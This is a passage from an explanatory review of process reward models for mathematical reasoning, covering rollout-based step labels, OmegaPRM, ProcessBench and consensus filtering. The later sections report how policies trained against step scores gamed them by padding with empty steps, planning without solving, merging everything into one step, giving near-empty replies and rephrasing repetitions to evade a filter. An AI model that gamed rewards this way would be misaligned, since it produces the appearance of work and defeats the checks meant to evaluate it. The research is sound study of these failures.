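Sampling rollouts costs less than hiring annotators, but it still takes a lot of compute. With eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. If Math-Shepherd's 440,000 solutions averaged only five steps, labeling them took nearly 18 million rollouts. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) identifies the fixed sampling in such pipelines as a bottleneck, because an obvious step gets as many samples as a doubtful one.

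Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind reduced the computation needed with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. A PRM can learn from the steps up to the first error, which is why OpenAI's labelers could stop early, and OmegaPRM relies on the same fact. To find the first error, it takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs k rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If they all fail, it searches the first half. It repeats this until one step is left.

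Take a 16-step solution whose first error is in step 11, with k = 8:

1. After step 8, some rollouts succeed, so the error is in steps 9 to 16.
2. After step 12, none succeed, so it is in steps 9 to 12.
3. After step 10, some succeed, so it is in step 11 or 12.
4. After step 11, none succeed, so it is step 11.

This takes 4 × 8 = 32 rollouts, compared with 16 × 8 = 128 for testing every step. For a solution of M steps, the number of rollouts grows with k log₂ M instead of kM, so a 64-step solution would need 48 rollouts instead of 512.

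Binary search assumes that rollouts can succeed before the first error but never after it. In the 10,004 example, the search would test step 2, find that all eight rollouts fail, and move to the first half of the solution. A single success after step 1 would then be enough for it to label step 2 as the first error. The search would never test step 3, after which seven of eight rollouts succeed, and that is good evidence that step 2 was not a fatal mistake.

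Luo and colleagues tried to limit such errors by having the model attempt each training question 32 times and dropping the questions it always or never solved. The model may fail to reach the right answer even from a correct partial solution if the question is too hard, and may recover from any mistake if it is too easy.

OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts. Each one is itself a solution, and if its answer is wrong the algorithm can search it for a new first error, so the attempts at one question grow into a tree of shared beginnings. To choose what to search next, it combines a bonus for less-visited parts of the tree with a priority:

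Q = α^(1 − c) · β^(length / L)

Here c is the soft label where the rollout began, and Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500 tokens. A failed 500-token rollout gets a priority of 0.83 if it began where c was 0.875, and 0.49 if it began where c was 0.125. The search therefore favors wrong answers from positions where the model usually succeeds, which is an automatic counterpart to OpenAI's selection of convincing wrong-answer solutions.

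With the same computing budget, testing every step produced 200,000 labeled examples, while OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Halving reduces the work only by a factor of four on a 16-step solution, so most of this gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

A version of Gemini Pro scored 51% on MATH500. Majority voting over 64 samples raised this to 67.2%, and weighting the votes with the resulting PRM, trained on 1.5 million of the examples, raised it to 69.4%, a further gain of 2.2 points, or 11 problems. Luo and colleagues also weighted the votes with a PRM trained on PRM800K, which gave 67.6%, and with one trained on Math-Shepherd's data, which gave 67.2%, no better than unweighted voting. Math-Shepherd's labels had outperformed human ones for LLaMA2-70B, but they didn't for Gemini Pro.

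Luo and colleagues also disagree with Wang and colleagues about whether to use soft or hard labels. In Luo and colleagues' test, a PRM classified individual steps with 70.1% accuracy when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard labels.

### Whose chance of success?

Both methods need a known answer for every training problem. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that the estimate removes the need for step annotation but still depends on the final answer. Both methods also need a completer, a model that finishes the solution from a given step. The label is the chance that this particular model reaches the correct answer from that step.

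Wang and colleagues found that larger completers agreed better with their hand labels. They also trained one completer without the questions whose solutions it would later complete, and its labels were much worse. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), which developed a similar method in parallel, used the same model to write and complete the solutions. It predicted that a more capable completer would reduce the noise.

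A stronger completer introduces labelling errors of its own, however. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the first error implied by rollouts with the first error marked by people. When the rollouts placed the error too early, it was usually on a question that the completer seldom solved. When they placed it too late, the completer had repaired the real error and failed only after more errors had accumulated. For the stronger of the completers tested, these late placements were mostly on questions that it usually solved. Zhang and colleagues studied how often rollout labels are wrong and how this affects a PRM.

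Ding and colleagues partly correct for the completer's ability by dividing a step's soft label by the completer's success rate when it starts from the problem alone, and capping the result at 1. If one model solves a problem 50% of the time and succeeds from a given step 40% of the time, the corrected label is 0.8. A better model with rates of 90% and 72% gives the same label. But a correct step from which every rollout fails still has a label of 0 after the correction.

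Dependence on a particular model is less of a drawback if that model is the policy being trained. *ProcessThinker* (2026) samples continuations from the current policy and uses their success rate directly as a reward, so the estimate changes with the policy.

A false step can still be likely to lead to the right answer, as in an example that Wang and colleagues present as a success for their PRM. A question from a Hungarian school-leaving exam concerns an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. Part of the task is to find the 13th term, which is −18. From 256 candidates, the PRM picked a solution with that answer, while the ORM picked one that answered −8. But the PRM's choice gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d instead of 108 + 15d, where d is the difference between neighboring terms. The PRM scored that step 0.85.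 The error is harmless if it carries over into the sum of seven terms, because d depends only on the gap between the two sums, and the solution reaches the correct value of d, −3. The score is therefore reasonable as an estimate of the chance of success from that step.

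## What automatic labels and best-of-N tests get wrong: the Qwen study

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team first repeated the Math-Shepherd recipe on a larger scale. They took about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and labeled every step by running eight rollouts from it. When used to choose among eight solutions per problem, the resulting PRMs did slightly worse than majority voting. They were also much worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on OpenAI's smaller set of human labels. The team traced these poor results both to the Monte Carlo labels and to best-of-N, the test that researchers had mostly used to judge PRMs.

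### How ProcessBench works

Best-of-N tests score a PRM only by the final answers of the solutions it picks. Another Qwen group with several of the same members (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had just built *ProcessBench*, which tests whether a model can find the error itself. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems are from the test sets of GSM8K (400 solutions), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). The last two contain olympiad-level problems. In each set, half of the solutions end in the right answer.

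Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution correct. A step could be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. The annotators did not label steps after the first error, because it is debatable whether a valid derivation from a false premise is correct.

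Even these annotators hesitated over the olympiad problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added more, up to five in total, until three gave the same answer. They discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions. Among the remaining Omni-MATH solutions that contained errors, the first three annotators had all agreed only 48% of the time.

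A model taking the test has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. For a PRM, the answer is the first step that scores below some cut-off. The F1 score then combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model locates the error at exactly the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A model that locates 60% of errors and passes 70% of sound solutions gets 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 / 1.3, or 64.6 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A model that locates 4% of errors and passes 95% of sound solutions gets 7.7, although the plain average of its two accuracies is 49.5. F1 stays low unless both accuracies are reasonably high, so a model cannot do well by passing every solution or rejecting every solution.

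The second scorer's figures are real. They belong to a PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's data and tested on Omni-MATH.

### Three sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues compared labeling methods by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. Two of the datasets contained the same 860,000 solutions, one labeled with rollouts and the other by a judge, a larger language model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) prompted to check each step. The best-of-8 column gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, and the other columns give F1 scores on ProcessBench.

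| Labels | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | F1 average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| judging model (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

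The PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored highest on ProcessBench, with less than a third as many examples as Qwen's Monte Carlo set. It also led on both olympiad sets, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems. But the two training sets also contain different problems, and PRM800K's solutions come from GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. OpenAI's labelers also had nearly the same task as ProcessBench's annotators, finding the first error, so their labels suit this test especially well.

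The comparison between rollout labels and the judge's labels is cleaner because only the labels differ. Rollout labels gave an F1 score 13 points higher on GSM8K but 16 to 20 points lower on the olympiad sets. The accuracies behind these scores suggest that the PRM trained on rollout labels did worse on olympiad problems because it rejected too many sound solutions. On OlympiadBench, it passed only 41% of them, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels passed 97%. When a problem is hard, the completer often fails even from a correct step, so the PRM learns to mark correct steps as wrong. By contrast, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 94% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions but located only 7% of the errors.

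Steps can also be labeled automatically without rollouts. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a label that favors steps which move a model towards the known answer, and reports that it consistently beat Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In best-of-8, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels came first and the one trained on human labels came third. This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the gap between them is one point and about two-thirds of it comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. All four PRMs also did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2. It is more telling that their best-of-8 scores were almost the same, although the best F1 score was nearly twice the worst.

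Zhang and colleagues think the main problem is that policies often reach right answers through wrong steps. ProcessBench measures how often this happens, because its annotators also checked the solutions with right answers.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions checked | Containing a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

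The share of right answers reached through wrong steps rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they had people check solutions written by the policy model in their own best-of-8 test. DeepMind's researchers assumed in 2022 that wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers, which is true of the grade-school problems they used but not of olympiad problems.

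Best-of-N tests favor PRMs that miss these wrong steps. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem, and the only two with the right answer both rely on an invalid deduction. A PRM that detects the error will give both a low score. It may then pick a solution with a wrong answer and a mistake that is harder to detect, which the test counts as a failure. A PRM that misses the error is more likely to pick one of the two right answers and pass.

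Many PRMs miss wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the error. Averaged over the benchmark's four problem sets, the rate was 3.8% for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data and 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K, the best result for any open PRM except Qwen's new ones. Those reached 53.9% (7 billion parameters) and 58.1% (72 billion). These averages give each set equal weight, though the GSM8K set has only seven such solutions. If every solution counts equally, the larger model's figure rises to about 66%.

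### Drifting towards the last step

The other bias Zhang and colleagues describe comes from how developers tune PRMs. Keeping whichever version does best in best-of-N favors PRMs that are good at recognizing correct final answers, and a PRM can do that while giving little weight to the steps in between.

Zhang and colleagues looked at where each PRM gave its lowest score. That score largely decides a solution's rank when the user multiplies the step scores, and completely decides it when the user takes the minimum. In four of the open PRMs, including the original Math-Shepherd model, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the position were random, a solution of five to nine steps, typical of ProcessBench, would have its lowest score there only 11% to 20% of the time. The share was much lower for Qwen's new PRMs. The researchers conclude that the other four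 had come to work more like ORMs.

The measurement shows that these PRMs relied heavily on the last step, but it does not show that tuning on best-of-N caused this, because the researchers compared finished models rather than following one PRM as its developers tuned it. Monte Carlo labels could also explain the reliance. The chance of success that such a label estimates falls to zero no later than the step that states a wrong answer, so a PRM that had learned these labels perfectly would often give its lowest score to the last step of a wrong solution.

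### Consensus filtering

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose *consensus filtering*, which labels every solution twice. The first label, from rollouts, marks the first error at the first step from which all eight attempts fail. The judging model then reads the solution and locates the first error independently. A solution stays in the training data only if the two labels match.

In the earlier example about the largest prime factor of 10,004, the rollouts put the first error at step 2, a correct step that the completer could not use. If the judge instead marked the false claim in step 4 as the first error, the two labels would differ and the filter would drop the solution. The filter probably works because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. Rollouts go wrong when the completer cannot finish a sound argument or repairs a faulty one, while the judge goes wrong when it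 misreads a step, so they are unlikely to pick the same wrong step.

The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs performed almost equally in best-of-8 tests.

Filtering also changed how hard and soft labels compared. The two kinds performed about equally on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were clearly better on both tests when only the 1.5 million filtered examples were used. Google DeepMind's OmegaPRM researchers had found that soft labels worked better, using unfiltered labels. Zhang and colleagues think noise had hidden the difference in their own unfiltered data. Soft labels give many fully correct steps a target below 1, which makes it harder for a PRM to separate right from wrong. Zhang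 and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, requiring more of the eight rollouts to succeed before a step counted as correct, and the PRM did worse on both tests as the requirement rose.

The team then used the filter to train the two PRMs it released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

| Scorer | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| majority vote | 66.2 | – |
| first attempt, unfiltered hard labels (7B) | 65.5 | 40.2 |
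| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| perfect choice among the eight | 74.7 | – |

The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 33 points higher than the first attempt on ProcessBench and 2 points higher in best-of-8. It also located errors better than the much larger model that had judged its training data. That model scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, even with a vote over eight samples.

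The gain cannot have come entirely from the filter, because on the 860,000 solutions filtering only performed as well as using the judge's labels, which scored 46.5. More data probably helped too, but only once the labels were clean. The first attempt used at least 3 million solutions without filtering and scored 40.2, almost the same as the 40.1 from 860,000.

The ORM in the table gives the clearest evidence against relying on best-of-N. It came within half a point of the 72-billion-parameter PRM in best-of-8, although its F1 score on ProcessBench was half as high. With 64 candidates and a slightly different set of benchmarks, the ORM beat the PRM by 60.5 to 59.2. Picking right answers evidently doesn't require much ability to locate errors.

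The smaller PRM also scored just below majority voting, 69.9 to 70.2, when it chose among eight solutions from a stronger policy, a 72-billion-parameter model. The small Math-Shepherd PRM had also scored below majority voting with a stronger policy.

### ProcessBench scores in 2025 and 2026

When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, the best PRM scored 56.5. Zheng and colleagues had trained it themselves on PRM800K. They also prompted 19 general language models to find the first error, and five did better than that PRM. The best of these, OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9, and none of the later results below is higher.

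| Year | Model | How it judges steps | F1 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-mini | prompted | 87.9 |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | scores each step directly | 78.3 |
| 2025 | GenPRM-32B | writes an analysis first | 77.6 |
| 2026 | TIPS, 4 billion parameters | writes an analysis first | 85.2 |
| 2026 | Gemini-3.8-flash | prompted, extended reasoning | 84.4 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-v3.2 | prompted, extended reasoning | 81.0 |
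| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | prompted, extended reasoning | 80.1 |
| 2026 | Claude-4.7-Opus | prompted | 79.3 |

The TIPS, GenPRM and Claude figures come from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces TIPS. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the other models from 2026 in *LSR-Ben*. Qwen's larger model still beat the twelve other PRMs they tested that score steps directly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM also had the strongest overall result in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

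Differences of a few points mean little, because researchers run the test in different ways. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off for some PRMs by maximizing F1 on the GSM8K part of the test, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes choosing it on the MATH part, and others fix it at 0.5. Universal-PRM-7B scored 74.3 in the TIPS comparison and 77.8 in Sun and colleagues' comparison. Some of the test's labels are probably also wrong, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so even a perfect judge might not score 100.

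High scores on ProcessBench also don't reliably carry over to other subjects. Sun and colleagues had people annotate 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems in the ProcessBench format. The larger Qwen PRM fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.4 on this set, and Gemini-3.8-flash with extended reasoning fell from 84.4 to 64.4. On flawed solutions, the four best PRMs missed the first error 53% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the four best general models. The general models more often flagged an earlier step that the annotators had accepted. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning did this in 42% of flawed solutions.

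### Does a better score mean better training?

Zheng and colleagues see wrong steps behind right answers as a weakness of reinforcement learning with outcome checks. If a policy's right answers on Omni-MATH resemble the ones they collected, about half of the solutions that get full reward from an outcome check contain flawed reasoning. A good PRM might keep those solutions from getting full reward.

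There is no clear evidence so far, however, that a PRM with a higher ProcessBench score trains a better policy. Zhang and colleagues did not use their PRMs in reinforcement learning, and they list the best way to do so as an open question. A higher score does not reliably bring a large gain in best-of-N either. Training with TIPS raised one 4-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, but its accuracy in picking among eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, when perfect choices would have given 78.1%.

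ProcessBench differs from training in two ways. It tests only whether a scorer can spot incorrect steps, so a scorer can do well on it while accepting true statements that make no progress, and a policy could learn to produce many of these. Its solutions also come from models that were not rewarded for fooling the scorer. Qwen's larger PRM fails to locate the first error in 35% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, which leaves many errors that a policy in training could exploit. When researchers at Berkeley trained a policy against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in 2026, the policy collapsed.

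## How policies exploit summed step scores: two training studies

A policy that earns the sum of its step scores can raise its reward by writing more steps, whether or not they help. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on step scores plus an outcome check. The model learned to fill its solutions with short, empty steps, and its accuracy fell below its starting level. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, introduced PURE, a method that replaces the sum with a minimum. Their policies trained for much longer before failing, but without an outcome check they eventually gave empty or irrelevant replies.

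### The arithmetic of padding

In the combined reward introduced earlier, o + α(r₁ + … + r_K), the outcome can add only a fixed amount, but the sum of step scores has no limit. Gao and colleagues gave a right answer 5 points, set α to 1 and used a PRM with scores between 0 and 1. With these settings, a five-step solution with every step scored 0.9 earns 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 if its answer is right and 4.5 if it is wrong. Adding ten filler steps scored 0.9 raises the reward by 9 in both cases. The padded wrong solution then earns 13.5, more than the unpadded right one, and the padded right solution earns 18.5.

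Even low-scoring filler steps increase the total reward. A step scored 0.12 adds 0.12, and 42 such steps add more than a correct answer does.

### Adding a PRM to an outcome check

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH. They trained the PRM with Math-Shepherd's recipe, using a 7-billion-parameter completer and hard labels from eight rollouts per step. They also trained an ORM, and both reward models started from the same model as the policy.

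Training with the outcome check alone raised accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding the ORM's score left it at 30.6%, probably because an estimate of whether the answer is right adds nothing when a program already checks it. Adding the PRM's scores cut accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions, and it fell further in later passes. The solutions also grew much longer and had many more steps. The objective's penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent these problems.

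One of the padded solutions answers a question about the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It opens with steps that contain no mathematics, such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Solve" (0.93). Later steps consist of a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji, and score between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42. Each step can add at most 1 to the return and a right answer can add 5, so the solution must have had at least 142 steps.

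A PRM trained on rollout labels can correctly give an empty step a high score, because the step barely changes the chance of success. The error is in adding the scores, which rewards the policy for the same chance of success again at every step.

Wang and colleagues had also given PPO a PRM score after every step, and their policies improved. The two studies used different models and training data, and neither shows why policies learned to pad in one study but apparently not in the other.

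### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the step scores that put a ceiling on the return. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

Every step's reward is then zero or less, so a solution's total reward cannot exceed its outcome reward. Adding a filler step leaves the total unchanged if the step scores above η and lowers it if the step scores below η.

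*Delta* replaces each score with its difference from the next one. In a solution with K steps, the last step earns only the outcome reward, the second-to-last keeps its own score, and for every earlier step

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

When training adds up the rewards from step k onwards, the intermediate scores cancel:

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + r_(K−1) = rₖ

The return of step k is therefore o + α rₖ, however many steps follow it. As in DeepMind's PRM-RL, the scores of later steps no longer count towards an earlier step's return. Delta differs from the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues in that it subtracts in the opposite direction, and a step's return depends on its score rather than on how much the score rose.

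The table applies these rules to an invented solution that reaches the right answer, with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Both o and α are 1, η is 0.85, and the policy adds ten filler steps at the end.

| Rule | Four steps | With fillers scored 0.9 | With fillers scored 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 4.5 | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| Clip | 0.95 | 0.95 | −5.55 |
| Delta | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

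Delta still leaves a small incentive to delay finishing. The return is o for the final step and o plus the step's own score for any earlier step, so at each point the policy does slightly better by writing another high-scoring step than by finishing. This bonus does not accumulate across steps as it does when step scores are summed. Applying Clip first removes the incentive, because a clipped score is never positive.

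Two familiar remedies for long outputs did not work reliably. The researchers padded a correct solution by appending nonsense steps, repeating a middle step or repeating the last sentence. With a fixed penalty per step, some padded versions still had higher returns than the original. Dividing the scores by the number of steps had the same problem once the last sentence was repeated often enough. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 average 0.67, but adding ten steps that each score 0.9 would raise the average to 0.85.

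### What the repaired scores added

The next table compares the rewards on MATH. In *greedy* decoding, the model always picks its most probable next token. The sampled figure is the accuracy of answers drawn at random from the model's distribution.

| Reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| outcome check | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| outcome check + ORM | 30.6 | 27.1 |
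| outcome check + PRM, after epoch 1 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| outcome check + normalized PRM, after epoch 2 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| outcome check + normalized PRM, after epoch 5 | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| outcome check + PRM with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| outcome check + PRM with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| outcome check + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Normalizing the scores as Shao and colleagues did in *DeepSeekMath* only delayed the collapse, which began in the third epoch. Clip and Delta both prevented it, and together they beat the outcome check alone by about one point on each measure.

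Gao and colleagues then tried the combination on six models, all of which had already gone through instruction training.

| Model | Greedy, outcome check | Greedy, with step scores | Sampled, outcome check | Sampled, with step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.6 | 31.4 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.3 | 70.9 | 66.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.3 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.1 | 60.5 | 56.4 | 58.2 |
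| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.2 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 81.2 |

Step scores added an average of 0.4 points to greedy accuracy, or about 18 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, and 1.2 points to sampled accuracy. The sampled gains are more convincing because all six models improved. But the tables give only one score per model, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs.

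The paper mostly reports larger improvements, which compare the trained models with the same models before any reinforcement learning. For example, sampled accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose by 28.5 points. The outcome check alone accounts for 27.2 of those points. The model's starting accuracy was also unusually low because its sampled answers often contained strange characters. The researchers could stop the PRM from doing harm, but it then contributed little to accuracy.

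### Replacing the sum with a minimum

Best-of-N often ranks solutions by their lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues argue that training should also aim to raise that score, because one bad step can ruin a solution even if the other steps are good.

Suppose w is the step with the lowest score. The return of step t is then

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Each step up to and including the worst receives the worst step's score, because those steps led the policy to it. Later steps receive nothing, since they can't change the minimum. In an earlier blog post, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) said they preferred a minimum to a product because their PRM can give negative scores, which don't work in a product, and because the product shrinks towards zero over a long solution.

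Existing training software adds rewards up. To use it unchanged, the researchers multiply each score by a *softmax* weight, which is largest for the lowest score:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

The temperature T controls how closely the total approximates the minimum. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 get weights of 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991. The weighted scores add up to 0.305, close to the minimum of 0.3. As T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and the returns match the definition exactly.

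The weights add up to 1, so a solution's total is a weighted average of its step scores and can't exceed the highest one. Padding can still raise the total slightly. In this example, a hundred filler steps scored 0.9 would raise it from 0.305 to 0.42, while the plain sum would rise from 2 to 92.

A solution from PURE's training runs shows how much the rule matters. The problem is to rotate one complex number around another. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The first mistake is in step 5. For this illustration, the researchers set T to 1 and left out the comparison with other solutions.

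| Step | PRM score | Return with sum | Return with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
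| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the step scores are summed, training makes the planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely, including the correct step 4, so the policy learns to plan without solving. With the softmax weights, every step becomes less likely, as it would after a failed outcome check, and the probability of the first wrong step falls the most.

### Training with PURE

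PURE trained a policy using a PRM that had learned from plentiful human labels, those in PRM800K, which neither DeepMind's nor OpenAI's study had done. The PRM scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, about the same as the best PRM when that benchmark appeared.

They trained three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares solutions within a group as GRPO does, but it subtracts the average reward of the other solutions from each solution's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained each model separately with each of three rewards: the outcome check alone, the PRM alone, and a mixture in which the PRM scored every solution but only 800 of the problems had known answers.

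With summed returns, training collapsed by step 25, both with the PRM alone and with the mixture. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, training with the PRM alone stayed stable until about step 270, after which the PRM's reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. Training with the mixture remained stable for all 500 steps.

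The researchers call summation the main cause of this reward hacking, but it is evidently most dangerous when little else constrains the policy. According to *Logs of PURE*, their own training records, summed returns were also stable when all 8,000 problems had known answers. The resulting model averaged 51.2, slightly above the 50.9 of a mixed-reward model trained with the same number of answers.

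Gao and colleagues also had an outcome check on every problem, yet their policy collapsed. One likely reason is that their PRM gave every step a positive score, so even nonsense steps raised the total reward, whereas PURE's PRM can give a bad step a negative score.

### Three exploits and their causes

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies exploited the PRM, each with a different cause.

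In the first, the policy thinks about the problem without solving it. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12, one model wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to apply. In the last step, it told the reader to combine the results, but it hadn't calculated any. This happens when the PRM scores planning much higher than solving and summed returns widen the gap. Some high-scoring habits, such as checking earlier work, are useful, so the researchers don't regard every such pattern as harmful.

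In the second, the policy writes its whole solution as one giant step. The PRM's software recognized steps by the blank lines between them, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines. The cause was the baseline, the average that training subtracts from a reward to get an advantage. An early version subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions once for every step. If that average is 0.05, two solutions that each have a total step reward of 0.3 end up with different advantages:

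- one step: 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25
- ten steps: 0.3 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.2

The researchers fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum solution length, so it no longer depended on the number of steps.

A giant step is a problem even when it contains real working. In one example, the model had to find the median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It placed the corners at coordinates that don't fit those lengths and answered √545, about 23.3, instead of 30. The whole solution was a single step, so the PRM couldn't score the placement separately from the arithmetic that followed.

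In the third exploit, the policy barely replies, writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. PURE's PRM reads from left to right, so it scores each step without seeing what comes next. It can't distinguish a harmless opening from a complete reply, and a harmless opening contains no error. Every PURE run that relied only on the PRM eventually showed reward hacking, most often of this kind. The researchers recommend adding some known answers and suggest that a generative step verifier might also help.

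Using the minimum step score as the reward may encourage very short replies. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so stopping early avoids the risk of a lower reward. Summing positive scores instead rewards extra steps, which led to the padding Gao and colleagues found. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports both failures with step rewards from generative verifiers. Averaging the step scores and combining the result with an overall verdict led to more and more steps, while a different method, which divided step rewards by the number of steps, led to single-step solutions.

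Checking final answers against known ones didn't prevent every collapse either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed-reward run on Qwen2.5-7B, training failed at training step 365, four steps after the first very long, repetitive solutions with correct answers appeared. The outcome check gave these solutions full reward, and the PRM's training data had no examples of endless repetition. The researchers tried withholding the reward from solutions that a program flagged as repetitive, but the policy switched to repeating itself in different words.

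### How much did the mixed reward help?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3 on five benchmarks after training with PURE's mixed reward and 48.3 after training with the outcome check alone, which used ten times as many known answers. The last column shows how much each benchmark adds to the five-point difference.

| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome check | PRM only | Mixed | Part of the 5-point gain |
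|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.8 | 79.4 | 81.8 | 82.6 | +0.64 |
| Minerva Math | 29.8 | 36.8 | 38.2 | 37.1 | +0.06 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.1 | 41.8 | 44.7 | 44.1 | +0.46 |
| AIME24 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 | −0.66 |
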